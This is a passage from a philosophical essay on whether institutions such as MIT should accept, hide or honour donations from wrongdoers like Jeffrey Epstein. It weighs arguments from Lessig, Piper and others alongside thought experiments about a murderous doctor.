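Unlike FTX's customers, Epstein's victims had no claim to these particular dollars, but they did have a claim against Epstein for what he did to them. MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* reports plans to donate $850,000 to sexual abuse victims, and Ito vowed to match the amount the lab had received by raising money for groups that support survivors of trafficking. This is a good way for an institution to give up its gains, but it is repayment only if the money reaches the people Epstein abused.

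### Whether to take the money

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by The Ethics Centre, makes the simplest argument for taking such gifts when she asks whether you would rather Jeffrey Epstein had $5 million or a scientist had it for research. Columbia Journalism Review attributes to Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's co-founder, the similar view that taking money from bad people and turning it into creative research is a good thing. It calls this the "transmutation" argument.

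The question leaves out what the donor gets, and Piper herself went on to reject the argument, which would be hard to resist if a gift only moved money. When a gift gives the donor cover, the recipient supplies it, and a recipient who knows this is helping the donor. MIT was open to a charge of complicity in this sense, and the FTX charities, as far as anyone has shown, were not. Accepting such gifts also affects incentives. Probably nobody commits a crime because a university might later accept his cheque, but Epstein tried several institutions and kept giving to one that didn't return the money.

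Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Ito's, argued that secrecy stops a donor from using a gift as cover. According to the Harvard Crimson's summary, his essay ranks donors from those who grew rich by doing nothing but good to those whose wealth comes from clearly wrongful behaviour. He placed Epstein just above the bottom, as a criminal whose wealth did not come from his crime. Lessig wrote that if a university is going to take such a person's money, it should do so only anonymously, so that he can't use the gift to improve his reputation. On this argument, people were wrong to treat the secrecy as a moral failing, because taking the money openly would have been worse.

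In *Lessig v NYT*, a page about his defamation suit against the New York Times over its account of the essay, Lessig insists that MIT made a mistake in taking the money, "even if anonymous". He reasoned that the secret would probably come out and would then hurt Epstein's victims and the people at the lab, some of whom would learn that a paedophile had helped to support them.

That reason is sound but too weak, because it makes the wrong depend on the risk of discovery. Even if the secret had been perfectly safe, staff who had suffered abuse would have been unknowingly working for a lab that was courting a sex offender, with no chance to object or leave. When the facts came out, one senior researcher, Ethan Zuckerman, decided to leave. Rayne, in *In Epstein's Wake*, quotes his explanation that it is hard to work on social justice "with a straight face" in a place that had violated its own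 values. MIT's Executive Committee said that the revelations were especially painful for people there who had themselves suffered abuse, and it criticised the decisions to accept the gifts and to hide them. It also objected that nobody had alerted the campus police to the visits of a registered sex offender, a warning that secrecy had made less likely. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom Köver and Fanta quote in *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*, was angry that Lessig's essay never mentioned the girls whom Epstein had abused.

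Others doubted that the gifts were ever anonymous in the way the argument requires. Singham (2019), in *The ethics of accepting ‘anonymous’ donations from bad actors*, thinks it naive to expect a man like Epstein to give money and want nothing in return. He points out that the people who mattered to Epstein knew who was paying. In a reply to a reader, he allows that a trust with no visible link to the donor might be different, though he expects such a donor would eventually reveal his role. So the argument for anonymity works best for donors who want nothing in return, who also need the least scrutiny.

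A commenter on *Moral contagion heuristic*, a blog post about guilt by association, adds that an organisation's willingness to take bad money is evidence about the organisation, since a badly run one will presumably mind less. Outsiders can use this evidence only if they know who the donors are, so a good organisation that takes the money in secret is harder to tell from a bad one.

This may be part of why people call money "tainted", a word that suggests the evil has rubbed off on it. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla (2020), in *Reputation management as an alternative explanation for the "contagiousness" of immorality*, tested whether people think of evil as contagious. They asked 100 Americans to imagine having to wear a Nazi armband, either over a T-shirt sleeve or under it, against the skin. Sixty-one chose to wear it against the skin. They said they didn't want to look like Nazi sympathisers,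 and hardly any worried about contamination. When students had to wear a real armband, more of them hid it if they were about to walk through a busy laboratory than if they stayed in private. The experiments used only one object, and money may be different, but MIT's administrators similarly kept Epstein's gifts and put them out of sight.

These objections show that accepting the money was a separate act with its own drawbacks, which the administrators had to weigh against the research. They don't show that the research was bad. A useful result is no less useful because Epstein paid for it, just as the thieving doctor's patient is still cured.

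### What the patients owe

A person who accepts a gift usually comes to owe the giver something. MIT's administrators tried to avoid this by withholding the president's letter, yet one of them also told Ito to let Epstein know that they appreciated his support. It is difficult to take someone's money year after year and owe him no courtesy, which is a good reason to refuse gifts from people one doesn't want to be grateful to. A dying patient, however, can't be as selective about who treats him.

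The patient owes a paid doctor mostly the fee. In *On Benefits*, Seneca discusses almost this case and asks why people feel they still owe a doctor something after paying him. He answers that they are grateful for the goodwill of a doctor who has become a friend, which the doctor doesn't sell. In Seneca's view, a patient owes nothing beyond the bill to a doctor who merely feels his pulse and puts him on the list of rounds. Seneca seems right, though the patient should still be polite and can be very glad that the doctor came.

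The doctor is a murderer, but he treated his patient out of compassion, so the patient owes him thanks. The patient can give only what is his own, however. He can write the doctor a letter, and a short one would be enough, or truthfully tell the court that the doctor was kind to him. He can't hide the doctor from the police or ask the victims' families to forgive the doctor, because justice for the victims isn't his to give away.

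The thieving doctor's patient owes her thanks, because she meant well by him and took a risk for his sake. He did nothing wrong, but he is alive because another patient went without, and he owes that patient thanks too, or at least help. It would be shabby of him to thank the doctor and take no interest in what happened to the other patient.

### From thanks to honours

Thanks come from the person who benefited. Praise can come from anyone, and the speaker can limit it to a single act, as in "that was a brave thing to do". Admiration is a feeling, and it tends to be about a person, even when a single deed prompts it. To give someone an honour, such as a medal, a title or a name on a building, is to publicly ask other people to share the admiration.

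In *When Artists Fall* (2019), the philosophers Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson argue that honouring someone identifies him as a person we ought to admire. They give three reasons against honouring great artists who have done terrible things. An honour can condone the wrongs, because it puts admiration ahead of other responses, such as anger, and holds the artist up as an example. It can also give the artist more credibility than he deserves, which makes people less likely to believe his victims. This can in turn help to silence the victims, who see how little their word would count against his.

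The argument about credibility is the strongest, and it applies well beyond art. Suppose a hospital names the murderer doctor its doctor of the year while nobody knows about his crimes. The award may be for admirable rescues, but it will make managers less likely to believe a nurse who reports that too many of his patients are dying, and that will make it easier for him to go on killing. In this way an honour can connect a good deed to an unrelated wrong, whatever the doctor intended.

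One objection is that people can admire someone's work without admiring the person. The comparison of the cancer researcher with the pet shop worker gives some evidence for this, since people praised one woman's work and thought the other kinder. But the psychologists had asked about work and character separately, and award ceremonies rarely separate the two. Another objection is that an honour can be specific. A bravery medal with a date and a place on it recognises one act, and a prize can go to a film instead of its director. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the more precisely an honour names what it is for, the less it implies about everything else. But it doesn't fully answer the victims, who may still have to watch their attacker walk on to a stage and receive applause.

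A third objection is that nobody has a spotless record, so the argument would end all honours. That doesn't follow, because the three reasons vary in strength. They are strong when the wrong is grave, the victims are alive and the honour is grand, but very weak when, for example, someone who was rude to colleagues twenty years ago wins a prize for chemistry.

Names on buildings and funds do especially badly by this standard. The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) reports that a trust Epstein made in 2014 listed MIT as a possible final beneficiary. The money would have provided financial aid for students through a "Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund". Financial aid is good, and a student who needed it would have had good reason to take it, but she would have had to put his name on her CV.

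The same is true of naming the hospital wing after the doctor who committed murder. A note in the ward's records that he saved a patient there in March would be accurate, and nobody could reasonably ask the hospital to delete it. But if his name were over the entrance, visitors would have to guess what the hospital admired him for, and the families of the people he killed would have to walk in underneath it.
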